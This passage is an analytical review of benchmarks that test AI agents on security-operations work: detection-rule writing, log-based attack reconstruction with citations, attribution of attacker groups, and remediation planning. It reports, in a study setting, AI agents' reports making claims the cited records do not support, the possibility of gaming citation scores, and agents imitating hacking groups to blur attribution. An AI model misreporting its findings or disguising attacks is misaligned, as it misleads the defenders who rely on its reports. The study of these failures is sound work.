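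The agents had the most trouble with attacks in which no single event looks malicious. In one scenario, an employee uses a valid password to download many files before resigning, all of which the employee is allowed to open. The agents' searches returned only 50–66% of the relevant events. In another, a fraudster sends ordinary-looking emails over several weeks to divert an invoice payment, and the searches returned 37–76% of the relevant events. An agent without an alert would also have to notice that something was wrong.

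### Turning a threat report into a detection rule

Hunters often take their hypotheses from published reports about attacks on other organisations. If a report describes a new way of stealing passwords, a hunter can search her own logs for it and then write a rule that raises an alert the next time it happens. CTI-REALM, which Microsoft researchers released in March 2026, tests whether an agent can write such a rule.

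Chakraborty and colleagues selected 37 public reports and detection references, carried out the attacks on real machines and cloud systems, and collected the logs. The 12 log sources each cover one to three days of attacks and harmless background activity. The main version has 50 tasks: 25 on Linux machines, 17 on Azure Kubernetes Service (Microsoft's system for running packaged applications across many machines) and eight on the wider Azure cloud.

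An easy task concerns the Linux command "at", which schedules a program to run later. The agent has to write a rule that detects when someone uses a shell (a program for typing commands) to pass a command to "at". Attackers can do this to keep their access to a machine. The agent can read the reports, look up ATT&CK techniques and existing Sigma rules, examine the log tables and run queries. It then submits a Sigma rule and a working query in KQL, Microsoft's language for searching logs.

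The score combines five parts:

| What the agent has to do | Share of the score | How it is graded |
|---|---|---|
| Find a relevant threat report | 12.5% | Model judge |
| Name the right ATT&CK techniques | 7.5% | Jaccard score |
| Examine the right log tables | 10% | Jaccard score |
| Run at least two successful queries | 5% | Yes or no |
| Write a good rule and query | 65% | F1 for the query, model judge for the rule |

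The software grades the query by checking each returned record against text patterns for the attack. In the example, the program's name has to match "at" and the command line has to show another command being passed to it. These patterns are a kind of detection rule, so they share some of the weaknesses of the Sigma labels. The model judge seems reliable on rules. On a sample of 20 tasks, Chakraborty and colleagues found that its ratings correlated with people's at 0.87 for Sigma rules, but only 0.48 for the choice of report.

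#### Scores

Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the 16 original model configurations, at 0.637 out of 1, and o4-mini scored lowest, at 0.360. GPT-5 scored 0.572 at its medium reasoning setting. With only 50 tasks, the margin of error for the top scores is about 0.07. Chakraborty and colleagues later tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and now give a range of 0.624 to 0.685 for the top three models, which implies that Mythos Preview scored 0.685.

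Opus 4.6's score of 0.637 includes 0.266 for the four preparatory parts, so it does not mean that 64% of the rules worked. The model earned 0.372 for the rule and query, which is 57% of the points available for them.

Some models hardly tested their queries. GPT-4.1 ran two successful queries in only one of the 50 tasks, while Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 46. The average score across models was 0.585 on Linux and 0.517 on Kubernetes, but only 0.282 on the wider cloud. All the cloud tasks involve complex attacks, whereas many of the Linux tasks involve a single step, so the gap may be due more to the complexity of the attacks than to the cloud itself.

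#### What the reports contribute

To test whether the agents used the threat reports, Chakraborty and colleagues reran five models on 25 of the tasks without the reports. Scores fell by 0.077 to 0.150, and the researchers concluded that the reports are essential for good detection rules.

The detailed results don't support such a strong conclusion. An agent without reports automatically scores zero for finding a relevant one, which probably accounts for about 0.11 of the 0.150 drop in Opus 4.5's score. The quality of the rules and queries fell by only 0.01 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

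This is probably because the task already describes what to detect. In the "at" example, the instructions name the command and how the attacker uses it, so the agent can write the rule without learning anything from a report. CTI-REALM therefore mainly tests whether an agent can turn a described behaviour into a working query. This is useful work for a SOC, but the hunter still has to supply the hypothesis. A version that gave the agent only the report and asked it to choose which behaviour to detect would be closer to hunting.

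The test also can't show how many false alarms a rule would raise over time. With at most three days of logs, a rule that matches one harmless event a week could easily look perfect. A SOC with 300 such rules would get about 300 false alarms a week. Chakraborty and colleagues recommend that people review the rules before they are used. That review should include running each rule over several months of the organisation's own logs.

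## Reconstructing the attack and proving each step from the records

Once a team knows it has an intruder, someone has to write an account of the attack that other people can check. Suppose a model correctly reports that Monday's attacker stole an administrator's password from the clerk's workstation and used it to copy contracts from the file server. If the report doesn't cite any records, the analyst deciding whether to disable the account can't tell it from a good guess and has to repeat the search herself. ExCyTIn-Bench can give full marks to such a guess, as it did to GPT-4o's answer about the inbox rule.

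*APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives credit only for attacker actions that a report proves from records. An APT, or advanced persistent threat, is a skilled attacker who tries to stay in a network unnoticed. The researchers started from 6,217 published reports and reconstructed 56 attacks with 523 separate actions. Software then generated the logs that each attack would have left on computers, on the network and in applications, mixed with ordinary activity. Only 10,507 of the 16.4 million records, or about one in 1,600, belong to an attack.

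In each of the 370 cases, the agent gets the logs for one attack, either complete or reduced in one of up to six ways. It starts with three leads, one from the attack and two from harmless activity, and isn't told which is which. It searches the logs and submits a report that lists the attacker's actions and the identifiers of the records that support each one. It can cite only records that its own searches returned.

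### What counts as proof

One reconstruction follows a 2019 attack by APT27, a hacking group. At one point w3wp.exe, the program that runs websites on a Windows server, creates a file called error2.aspx. Attackers often plant files of this type to control a server through its website.

The file log records the creation of error2.aspx but lists the creator only by process number. The process log links that number to w3wp.exe but doesn't list the file. An analyst needs both records to prove that w3wp.exe created error2.aspx, and together they form a sufficient set.

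An action can have several sufficient sets, for instance when two logs both recorded the start of the same program. If $\mathcal{B}_q$ contains all the sufficient sets for action *q*, a collection of records *S* proves the action when it includes at least one of them in full:

$$S \text{ proves } q \iff B \subseteq S \text{ for some } B \in \mathcal{B}_q$$

Of the actions that can be proved from the complete logs, 70.1% require at least two records, and 63.4% can be proved by more than one set of records. A grader that looked for one particular record would therefore often accept an incomplete proof or reject a complete one. When Wang and colleagues rescored GPT-5.5's reports, counting any one relevant record as sufficient proof, its score rose from 41.4% to 50.7%.

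Some actions are patterns, such as a machine contacting a server at regular intervals. To prove this pattern, an agent may have to cite at least three contacts, with the longest gap between consecutive contacts no more than twice the shortest. In one case, DeepSeek-V4-Pro got no credit because it cited three contacts with gaps of about 8,945 and 2,184 seconds, a ratio of 4.1. Its searches had also returned three contacts with gaps of about 4,457 and 3,569 seconds, which would have been enough.

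The researchers had to define the sufficient sets in advance, so an agent that finds a valid proof they didn't think of gets no credit.

### From the logs to the report

Wang and colleagues apply the same test of proof to the logs, to the records that the agent's searches returned, and to the records that its report cites. In an invented investigation, the counts might be:

| Count | Meaning | Example |
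|---|---|---|
| *N* | Actions in the attack | 20 |
| *R* | Actions that the available logs can prove | 18 |
| *O* | Actions whose proof the agent retrieved | 9 |
| *K* | Actions whose proof the report cites | 5 |

The share of the attack that the report proves is the product of three ratios:

$$\frac{K}{N} = \frac{R}{N}\cdot\frac{O}{R}\cdot\frac{K}{O} = \frac{18}{20}\cdot\frac{9}{18}\cdot\frac{5}{9} = 25\%$$

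Proving the 15 actions that this report fails to prove would have required better logs for two, a better search for nine, and only a more complete report for four. The benchmark's main score is citation coverage, *K*/*R*, which excludes the two actions that no agent could have proved. Here it is 5/18, or 28%.

To limit the cost, the researchers ran their main study on ten of the 56 attacks. Averaged over eleven models, the agents retrieved sufficient evidence for 44.3% of the provable actions and cited it for 25.0%. The table shows some of the models:

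| Model | Proof retrieved (*O*/*R*) | Retrieved proof cited (*K*/*O*) | Citation coverage (*K*/*R*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.5% | 63.8% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.1% | 60.0% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 71.4% | 41.4% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 45.7% | 66.9% | 30.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 46.8% | 64.6% | 30.2% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 18.3% | 23.5% | 4.3% |

The averages depend heavily on which models are in the list. Four are older MiniMax models, all with citation coverage of 9.7% or lower. Without them, the averages are 56.9% for retrieval and 35.7% for citation. The list has no Claude or Gemini models, and OpenAI has since released newer models. All eleven ran in Codex, OpenAI's agent framework, and a different framework can change how much of the retrieved proof ends up in the report.

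The agents did much more than follow their leads. With complete logs, following the leads alone returns proof of only 16.4% of the provable actions. GPT-6 Astra retrieved proof of 80.3%.

Across all its cases, GPT-6 Astra cited proof for 39% of the attackers' actions. The logs lacked proof for another 18%, and its searches missed the proof for 20%. For the remaining 22%, it retrieved the proof but left it out of its report. Better reports would therefore help it at least as much as better searches. In 80% of the omissions, the report cited none of the records relevant to the action.

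Models also had far more trouble when they had to combine two records to prove an action. They retrieved the records for 28.1% of these actions and cited them for 11.6%, compared with 60.1% and 42.8% when one record was enough.

The count of retrieved records includes some that the agent saw only as a shortened preview and so did not read in full. In one case, though, the researchers could check the full text of what came back. A single search by MiniMax-M3 returned 22 records with complete proof of five actions, including the delivery of the first malicious program, but the report did not cite sufficient evidence for any of them.

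An agent could game citation coverage by citing every record it had seen, since the score does not penalise irrelevant citations. GPT-6 Astra evidently did not do this, because none of the records its reports cited came from harmless activity.

GPT-6 Astra's investigation of the 2019 APT27 attack is a good example of what the benchmark counts as a failure. The model used 22 searches and lookups to follow a suspicious web request to the creation of error2.aspx, trace process numbers to several other programs, and match one program's outbound connection to a record in the network logs. It retrieved proof of all 13 actions but cited proof of ten. For one of the other three, the report included the record in a description of a program instead of beside the action. For the other two, it left out the record of a program ending. A colleague could have easily checked most of this account, so its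 score of 10/13 (77%) probably understates how useful it was.

The setting is probably easier than a real investigation in some respects. The typical attack in the collection lasts about three hours, whereas real intruders of this kind can stay for months, and the generated background activity may be more regular than that of real employees. The collection also has only ten attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol leads MiniMax-M3 by 11.5 points, but when the researchers statistically varied the mix of attacks, the range of plausible differences included zero.

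### Losing part of the logs

SOCs rarely have complete logs. They delete old records to save money, and some machines have no monitoring software. Wang and colleagues imitate such gaps by hiding some of the records from the agent:

| Condition | What the agent can search | Actions that the logs can prove |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Everything | 97.3% |
| Sampled | All computer logs, but only about half of the groups of related network records | 94.7% |
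| Endpoint only | Records from the computers themselves | 85.3% |
| Tampered | Everything except the records needed to prove one chosen action | 85.3% |
| Short retention | The last eight hours of computer logs and four to six hours of other logs | 65.3% |
| Network only | Records from network monitoring | 37.3% |
| Control | Everything except some harmless records, as many as in the tampered condition | 97.3% |

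How much a team can prove depends on what its logs record as well as how many logs it has. In *An Empirical Study of Observability Limits in Advanced Software Supply Chain Attacks*, Tan, Brierley and colleagues (2026) re-enacted seven attacks in which the attacker hides malicious code in software that the victim installs. They released the roughly 590,000 resulting events as a dataset called SynthChain. They used fixed rules, rather than a language model, to look for up to five steps: installing the software, signing in, downloading more code, connecting to an outside machine, and sending data out.

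The best single log source recovered fewer than 40% of the expected steps. Combining two complementary sources improved the reconstruction by a factor of about 1.6, but the gain depended on which two. For example, the log of ordinary web traffic held traces of two attacks in which the malicious code contacted the attacker without encryption. In another attack, the code used an encrypted connection and left traces in the log of encrypted sessions instead. Of the 40 log files the researchers collected, 18 held no trace of an attack.

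The 40% figure is what Tan and colleagues' simple rules recover from one source. The 85.3% that endpoint logs can prove in APTInvestBench is higher, but Wang and colleagues' endpoint condition combines several kinds of logs. Tan and colleagues' rules can also miss steps that the logs contain. The rules never found a continuous path of linked records from one step to the next, even though the researchers confirmed by hand that the expected traces were there. A good investigator might therefore recover more than 40%.

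#### Gains that hide losses

Having enough evidence in the logs does not mean that an agent will find it. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues compare only actions that both the complete and the reduced logs can prove. For endpoint logs, 41 actions qualify. With eleven models, this gives 451 results:

| | Proven with endpoint logs | Not proven with endpoint logs |
|---|---|---|
| **Proven with complete logs** | 80 | 44 |
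| **Not proven with complete logs** | 37 | 290 |

The agents' reports proved 124 of the 451 actions with complete logs and 117 with endpoint logs, so citation coverage fell from 27.5% to 25.9%. With endpoint logs, the reports no longer proved 44 (35.5%) of the 124 actions they had proven with complete logs. The total fell by only seven because they proved 37 other actions.

The newly proven actions do not make up for the ones no longer proven, so a SOC that looked only at the totals might wrongly conclude that it could do without its network logs. In the Monday case, one report might prove how the attacker reached the file server and another how the email arrived. Each proves one action, but only the first gives the team a reason to disable the administrator's account. GPT-5.6 Luna's total rose from 10 actions to 18, even though it no longer proved half of the original ten.

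Another run on the APT27 attack shows how an agent can miss evidence that is still in the logs. The two records that prove the creation of error2.aspx come from the server itself, so both conditions include them. With complete logs, MiniMax-M3 searched the server's records and found both. With endpoint logs, it never retrieved them. It searched for web-access records, which were not available, even though it had a list of the available log sources from the start.

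#### How much is chance

Some of the 35.5% is probably random, because each result comes from a separate investigation and a model may search differently the second time even if the logs are identical. The researchers did not measure this variation. In the appendix, they calculate ranges for the changes in coverage by varying the mix of attacks, but they state that these ranges do not cover variation between repeated runs of the same case.

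The control condition gives a rough idea of its size, because it removes only harmless records. Even there, the agents lost the proof of 21 of the 81 actions that they had proven with complete logs, or 26%. The counts for individual models in the appendix also allow a comparison by developer:

| Models | Proofs lost with endpoint logs | Proofs lost in the control |
|---|---|---|
| Five from OpenAI | 16 of 80 (20%) | 10 of 55 (18%) |
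| Six from MiniMax and DeepSeek | 28 of 44 (64%) | 11 of 26 (42%) |

The OpenAI models lost about as many proofs in the control as they did without the network logs, so there is little sign that the missing logs hurt their results. The other models lost far more in both conditions. The overall figure of 35.5% describes neither group well, though these numbers are small and the two columns cover somewhat different attacks.

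The missing logs seem to have misled some searches. In the control, the agent failed to retrieve the proof in only five of the 21 losses, and in the other 16 it retrieved the proof but did not cite it. With endpoint logs, the agent failed to retrieve the proof in 32 of the 44 losses, and 25 of those 32 came from three models: MiniMax-M3, MiniMax-M2.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Running every case several times with the same logs would show more clearly how many losses the missing logs cause.

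### Putting the steps in order

An account of the attack must establish the order of the actions as well as prove that each one happened. For example, if the administrator signed in to the file server before the attacker stole the password, the sign-in was probably legitimate.

*DiagChain* tests whether an agent can build an ordered chain of steps and cite evidence for each one. Its 69 cases come from 23 sets of attack logs, including the eight attacks in ExCyTIn-Bench. Each set appears in three versions: the attack evidence alone, the same evidence with some harmless or distracting records, and a broader selection of raw logs. The reference chains contain 849 steps in all.

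The benchmark scores five things separately: whether the agent's searches returned evidence for each step, whether it grouped the evidence into the right steps, whether it put the steps in order, whether it cited the right evidence for each step, and how much relevant evidence it found but left out. The order score is the share of pairs of steps that the agent put in the correct order. Monday's email, script, password theft and sign-in form six pairs. A report that put the password theft first would reverse two of them and score 4/6, or 67%, but its text-similarity score in CyberTeam would hardly change.

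The best of the six model configurations got 39.6% of the steps right at every stage, from searching for the evidence to putting it in order. The two smaller models, Qwen-3-32b and Llama 4 Scout, most often failed by not using evidence they had found. Llama 4 Scout's searches returned 72% of the relevant evidence, but it cited only 34% in the steps of its chains. The larger models more often put the evidence in the wrong order.

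GPT-5.5 was one of the larger models, yet it ordered 90–97% of the pairs of steps correctly on the longest chains. These results are compatible because one misplaced step can affect many others. In a chain of 20 steps, moving the last step to the front reverses only 19 of the 190 pairs, so the score is still 90%, but every step is now in at least one reversed pair.

GPT-5.5 was also tested on APTInvestBench, and the results of both tests suggest that its reports left out over a quarter of what it could have shown. In DiagChain, its searches returned 84.5% of the relevant evidence and its steps cited 61.9%, which is 73% of what it had found. In APTInvestBench, it cited proof for 71% of the actions whose proof it had retrieved. The close match may be a coincidence, since DiagChain counts pieces of evidence and APTInvestBench counts actions.

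One author checked all of DiagChain's reference chains against the source records, but nobody repeated the check independently. The steps are also mostly in chronological order, so a perfect score does not show that the model understood which step made the next one possible.

### Choosing the searches in advance

If models often miss evidence or fail to combine it, one remedy is to do part of the search for them. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis*, Cadet, Koh and colleagues (2026) built a system that runs a fixed library of queries for known signs of attack. The queries condense thousands of records into short summaries, such as a ranked list of serious alerts. The system picks the seven summaries closest in meaning to each question and gives them to the model, which writes an answer.

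In one case involving a fake authenticator program, the alerts identified a suspicious machine only by its IP address. A summary of sign-ins linked the address to a user and a computer name, and a summary of downloads showed that the machine had fetched a PowerShell script from an outside server. The model had to use the shared address to connect the alerts, the sign-ins and the download.

On 129 questions about 17 malware infections, Claude Sonnet 4 gave 94% of the correct answers on average, and DeepSeek V3 gave 89%. GPT-5.2 gave 68%, partly because it tended to list suspicious items from a single source. All three models are now old. In the fake authenticator case, the alerts alone would have supplied 40% of the answers. Without the summaries, Claude Sonnet 4 could fit only 158 of the 3,694 raw log entries into its input and scored 50%.

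Cadet and colleagues also tested the system on a staged attack on Active Directory. The attacker, working from an ordinary user's account, requested a digital certificate in an administrator's name and used it to sign in as that administrator. Each record looks legitimate by itself, and the fraud appears only when someone compares the name on the request with the user who received the certificate. Claude Sonnet 4 made this connection. It and DeepSeek V3 each listed 25 of the 26 steps in the attack, with no false ones.

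These scores are far above the 25% average in APTInvestBench, but the tasks are much easier. The 17 infections left fewer than 95,000 log entries in total, while a single attack in Wang and colleagues' main study has at least 109,000 records. The malware cases are also public training exercises with published solutions, which the models may have seen in training.

More importantly, Cadet and colleagues developed the queries for the kinds of attack in the test and checked them against known attack data. The system can miss anything the query library does not cover. The best models missed the 26th step because the relevant query had filtered out the evidence. An attack that used an unfamiliar method could leave much larger gaps, and the model would have no way to search for the missing evidence.

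The system's citations are also less precise, because they point to a summary, such as the list of serious alerts, rather than the individual records behind it. An analyst can see where an answer came from but has to go back to the logs to check it.

### Right records, wrong claim

Even a precise citation does not guarantee that the claim beside it is true. APTInvestBench calculates citation coverage by pooling all the records cited for the attacker's actions and checking whether they include a sufficient set. This calculation does not check the claims themselves, so a report can earn full credit for an action it describes wrongly.

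Wang and colleagues read some of the reports and found several claims that the records did not fully support. One report described contacts with an outside server every ten minutes, but the two connections it cited were 75 minutes apart. Another treated a command a user had typed on a machine as an attack through a web server. In a third case, the records showed that someone had created a scheduled task, but not that it ever ran.

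The researchers checked an earlier set of 56 reports, all by MiniMax-M3, for a particular attacker action. Only 17 mentioned it. Five of those included a specific detail that the records did not support, and the researchers could not tell whether another eight did the same. The sample is too small to estimate an error rate, but it shows that somebody has to read the claims as well as count the citations.

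GPT-5.6 Sol was more careful in a case with only network logs. The attack used a malicious program called Spyder and involved ten actions. The network logs could support seven of them, and the agent proved six. It had no records from the computers, so it did not guess which programs had run there. It suspected that the attacker had sent out stolen data, but listed this as a hypothesis. An analyst reading the report could see which parts of the attack still needed evidence.

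## Naming the attacker

Security researchers use "attribution" for three tasks. The first is tracing an event on a single machine to its cause, such as finding that w3wp.exe created error2.aspx. The second is showing that several incidents belong to one campaign, and the third is naming the group or state behind an attack. The first task is part of reconstructing the attack, and the logs may be enough to do it. The other two require comparison with other attacks.

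For a SOC, linking an attack to a campaign is often more useful than naming the attacker. If Monday's password stealer had turned up in earlier break-ins where the attackers also created a hidden account, the team would know to look for one.

### Evidence that others can share or copy

The main kinds of evidence are all fallible:

| Evidence | What might link Monday's attack to a known group | Why the link could be wrong |
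|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | The script contacted an address from an earlier attack | Somebody else may have rented the address since |
| Malware | The password stealer shares code with a known program | Groups share, sell and steal programs |
| Techniques | The attacker took the same steps as the group | Many groups take these steps, and ATT&CK describes them publicly |
| Targets | The group has robbed similar companies | Several groups may want the same contracts |
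| Working hours | The attacker kept office hours in one time zone | Many countries share a time zone, and attackers can choose when to work |

Malware shared between groups can mislead analysts about who carried out an attack. *Hesperus is Phosphorus* (Roa, Suarez-Roman and Tapiador, 2025) reports that analysts first attributed all attacks using Winnti, a program for controlling machines remotely, to one "Winnti Group", and later discovered that several groups were using it. Different groups can also attack the same target, as when two Russian groups broke into the same US political party, APT29 in 2015 and APT28 in 2016.

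*The Attribution Story of WhisperGate* (Adamov and Carlsson, 2025) examines a January 2022 attack on the Ukrainian government. The attack's indicators overlapped with those of the group Sandworm, but there was also strong evidence for another group, Ember Bear. Both are units of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, so an analyst who confused the two could still have named the right agency.

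### One group with many names

Security companies name attacker groups independently, from data they rarely share. APT29, for example, is also called Cozy Bear and Nobelium (*CTIConnect*, 2025). Roa and colleagues collected 3,287 names and linked those that public sources list as aliases, which produced 977 clusters. Most clusters contain a single name, but 2% contain 15 or more, and the largest has over 500.

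That largest cluster is certainly not one group, because it includes both APT41, which is Chinese, and Lazarus, which is North Korean. A single questionable alias connects the 114 names around Lazarus to the other 400. Elsewhere, one source lists "Grizzly Steppe" as another name for APT29. The US government had used that name for an operation that involved both APT29 and APT28, so the alias merges the two groups.

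A model's answer is hard to grade when a group has several names. A grader that accepts only the exact name in the answer key will reject "Cozy Bear", another name for APT29, but one that follows every chain of aliases in Roa and colleagues' graph would accept "Lazarus" for an attack by APT41, a different group. Names also change over time. Analysts often use a provisional label until they are ready to name a group, and they later linked one such label, UNC2452, to APT29.

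### Reports with the names removed

CTIBench's attribution task uses 50 published reports about attacks by known groups. Alam and colleagues replaced the names of the group, its campaign and its malware with a placeholder and asked models who was responsible. An answer is correct if it matches the group's name or an alias, and plausible if it names a related group.

| Model (2024) | Correct | Correct or plausible |
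|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 52% | 86% |
| Llama 3 70B | 52% | 80% |
| GPT-3.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 38% | 74% |
| Llama 3 8B | 28% | 36% |

In one plausible answer, GPT-4 named APT35 instead of MuddyWater. Both are Iranian groups that attack targets in the Middle East. In an incorrect answer, it named APT29 instead of APT41, partly because APT29 had been active since 2012, which is also true of many other groups.

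The researchers intended "plausible" for reports with too little detail to identify the group. But the grading procedure checks only whether the group the model named is related to the correct one, so a model also gets this credit when the report contains enough evidence to tell them apart. The procedure also follows chains of aliases of any length, though the researchers checked the answers by hand as well.

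*AthenaBench* (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2025) includes a successor to this task with 100 items. GPT-5 rewrote each report as a list of facts about what "they" did, and people checked the lists for giveaways such as "the Russian GRU hacking group". The rewriting also removed every sentence that named another group. This prevents some leaks but discards comparisons with other groups' attacks, which an analyst would want. GPT-5 scored 39% on the task, GPT-4o 35%, and GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 31% each.

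Both tests are too small to separate models with similar scores. GPT-5 scored 30% on the 50 public AthenaBench items, which implies about 48% on the other 50.

Scores for newer models depend heavily on the scoring rules. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, ran ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on CTIBench and AthenaBench. CTIBench offers a strict score and a lenient one that credits aliases and related groups, while AthenaBench offers only a strict one. A model's scores under these rules differed by as much as 70 percentage points, and the median difference was 33.5 points.

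The two tests also ranked the models differently. Kendall's tau between the rankings was 0.24, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. If there were no ties, the tests agreed on which model was better for about 62% of pairs, compared with 50% for random rankings. Berriche and colleagues mainly blame incompatible scoring rules, but the small number of items must also contribute.

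### Reasoning or recall

A model can name the right group by remembering what the group usually does or by remembering the published report on the incident. Analysts also rely on what they remember of a group's habits, but remembering reports is useless in a new incident, because nobody has written one about it yet.

One way to check for memorisation is to test a model on reports published after its training data ends. On CTIBench, GPT-4 correctly named the group in 18 of 31 older reports (58%) and 8 of 19 newer ones (42%). Alam and colleagues conclude that memorisation helps to some extent. That is likely, but with so few reports the gap could easily be due to chance. Gemini 1.5 was correct more often on the newer reports (42%) than on the older ones (35%), although its plausible score fell.

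Searching the web gives a model another way to find the report. On AthenaBench, web search raised GPT-5's score from 39% to 63%. The researchers had reworded the reports to make the answers hard to look up, and they credit the improvement to better retrieval and reasoning. But their sample item still contains the names of three malicious programs and several exact web addresses used in the attack. A search for those would probably find an article that names APT41. To measure reasoning, the test could block articles about the incident while allowing older reports about the same groups.

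*CyLens* (2025) reports that a model with a billion parameters, specialised for threat intelligence, scored 80% on naming threat actors, while GPT-4o scored 40%. The smaller model had probably learned which names go with which descriptions, since a model of that size is unlikely to reason better than GPT-4o.

Some of the expected names are also doubtful. In one CyLens example about Log4Shell, a software flaw, the expected threat actor is Mirai. Mirai is a network of hijacked devices, not a group of people, and many attackers have exploited Log4Shell. OpenAI's o1 answered "outside attacker", which the researchers count as a failure, although this vague answer is arguably more accurate than "Mirai".

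Adamov and Carlsson found that ChatGPT pointed more strongly to Ember Bear after they fine-tuned it or gave it additional intelligence. They conclude that AI with proper fine-tuning can solve the attribution challenge. Their support for this is thin because they tested only one attack and had already established its perpetrator from published reports.

### Linking incidents without naming anyone

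A team can connect two attacks without knowing who carried them out. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) tests this separately from naming the attacker. In one task, the model decides whether an address shows that two sets of events share infrastructure. In another, it chooses a campaign from a list of candidates. In a third, it decides whether someone planted a clue to imitate another group's tools. Separate tasks show where a model goes wrong better than a single score for naming the group does, though the list of candidates makes the campaign task easier than it would be in a SOC.

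According to *CTIFoundry* (2026), CTIConnect has models write campaign summaries and profiles of groups from several reports. The reports come in clusters, so the model apparently has to combine related reports but doesn't have to work out which ones are related.

Attributing attacks by behaviour alone is difficult even for purpose-built software. *ARCANE* (2026) describes a statistical system, not a language model, that accumulates evidence about attackers across campaigns. Its attributions had an average confidence of only 14%, because the attackers' behavioural fingerprints were hard to tell apart.

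### CFA-Bench asks about the flaw

De Santis, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CFA-Bench*, list threat attribution among the forensic tasks they study. The researchers, mostly from Politecnico di Torino and Huawei, staged 20 attacks on 13 kinds of server software and recorded the network traffic. An agent reads the recording, can search the web, and has to establish four things:

- whether the attack succeeded
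- which service the attacker targeted
- whether that service was vulnerable
- which known flaw the attacker used, identified by its number in the public CVE catalogue

None of these identifies the attacker. The researchers drew on public sources of attack code, so the CVE number is weak evidence of who carried out an attack.

GPT-4o was tested with three ways of organising the agent's work. The simplest, which alternates between reasoning and using a tool, identified the service in 42.3% of cases and the CVE in 14.3%. A version that separated reasoning from action never found the right CVE.

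On the yes-or-no questions, the agents scored lower than a program that always answered "yes" would. Fifteen of the 20 attacks succeeded, so that program would score 75% on whether the attack succeeded, while the agents scored between 13% and 24%. On whether the service was vulnerable, it would score 80%, and the best agent scored 42.8%. Such low scores suggest that many runs produced no answer that the grader could recognise. The grader matched simple text patterns, and a run that exceeded the model's input limit counted as wrong. The scores are therefore poor evidence of GPT-4o's judgement, and GPT-4o is also an old model.

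### When techniques are the only evidence

In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) examined how far techniques alone can identify a group. They had AI agents imitate five well-documented groups in simulated networks. In the ten exercises where the agents got far into the network, 55–80% of the techniques they used appeared in ATT&CK's profile of the imitated group. In the early stages, the agents behaved alike whichever group they were imitating.

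The researchers conclude that AI fundamentally undermines attribution based on techniques, and that almost anyone could now make an attack look like the work of a particular state. The evidence for the second claim is weaker. The main results compare each attack only with the profile of the group it imitated, and a 60% match means little if the attack also matches 60% of another group's profile. The researchers also did not ask analysts to name the attacker from the records. Balassone and colleagues write that the agents' activity bore little resemblance to the assigned profiles and was too generic to tell the groups apart. Such activity would leave an analyst unable to name any attacker, rather than lead them to name the wrong state.

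All the attacks used one model and one agent framework, so other systems might leave more distinctive traces. The agents also used none of the groups' own malware, which an analyst would normally also look for. Still, a benchmark that gives only a list of techniques may have no single right answer.

### Credit for "unknown"

Like ExCyTIn-Bench, CTIBench gives a model an incentive to guess when it is unsure. Balassone and colleagues cite earlier research that found language models inconsistent and overconfident when attributing attacks.

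Penalising wrong names would change the incentive. Suppose a correct name earns one point, "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong name costs *c* points. A model with probability *p* of being right should answer only if

$$p - c(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

If a wrong answer loses one point, the model should name a group only when its confidence is above 50%. If a wrong answer loses three points, the threshold rises to 75%. If GPT-5 named a group for every item in AthenaBench, its 39 correct and 61 wrong answers would score −22 with the one-point penalty, which is worse than the zero it would score by always answering "unknown".

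"Unknown" should earn credit only when the evidence is insufficient. Otherwise, a model could score well by always giving that answer. Test builders could present the same incident twice, once with distinctive malware and once without, and reward a model for naming the group in the first version and answering "unknown" in the second.

Evaluators can also grade a model's stated confidence. About 70% of the answers that a model gives with 70% confidence should be correct. Checking this takes far more than 50 or 100 items, because a set that small has only a few answers at each level of confidence. The survey *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* reports that analysts in CyberThreat-Eval judged whether confidence was appropriate, and that no tested model wrote acceptable reports on complex attribution.

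The answer key is usually a security company's own judgement, so even a well-calibrated model may only be good at predicting what that company would conclude. Asking the model for separate confidence levels for the state, the agency and the group would help. In the WhisperGate case, a model could then report that it was nearly certain the GRU was responsible but undecided between Sandworm and Ember Bear.

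## Repairing the damage and holding back from wrong action

Once the team knows what the attacker did, it has to repair the damage without leaving the attacker a way back in or disrupting healthy systems. It might delete the password stealer but overlook a scheduled task that downloads it again every night. It might also take the wrong server offline, which would stop half the company from working while the attacker carried on elsewhere. The SecRespond benchmark tests whether models make the first kind of mistake, and OpenSec tests whether they make the second.

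### Ten frozen machines

In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), from Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, set up ten cloud machines, eight running Linux and two running Windows. They broke into each one over the network and then saved a snapshot of its disk. They chose the attacks to resemble those on 372 real compromised machines. On all eight Linux machines, the attacker ended up mining cryptocurrency.

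The agent can read the whole disk. It also gets the alerts, vulnerability scan and settings check from the security product that was running on the machine. Just 30–40% of the attacker's actions raise an alert, and the rest leave only files and changed settings. The agent writes reports on the intrusion, the software flaws and the weak settings, and a plan for fixing everything, but it does not carry out the plan.

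Security experts broke the ten cases down into 280 checkpoints. For detection, a checkpoint is worth up to three points: one for reporting the problem, one for citing evidence such as a file path, and one for linking it correctly to the attack. For planning, a checkpoint is worth up to two points: one for a correct fix and one for completeness, which covers verification, unusual cases and side effects. Some checkpoints count only for detection or only for planning. Three models act as judges, and the researchers average their scores.

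### One backdoor with an alert and one without

On the SSH-Miner machine, the attacker guesses the main administrator's password, installs a mining program and sets up three ways to survive a clean-up. The first is a scheduled task, which raises an alert. The second is a command in .bashrc, a file that Linux runs whenever the administrator opens a command line, and no alert points to it. The third is a disguised system service.

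Claude Opus 4.6 got all three detection points for the scheduled task and one of the two planning points, the score for a plan that correctly removes the task but doesn't check that the removal worked. It scored zero on both detection and planning for the command in .bashrc. If the team followed this plan, the attacker's command would run again the next time the administrator signed in.

The other models did much the same. These are the averages for all 23:

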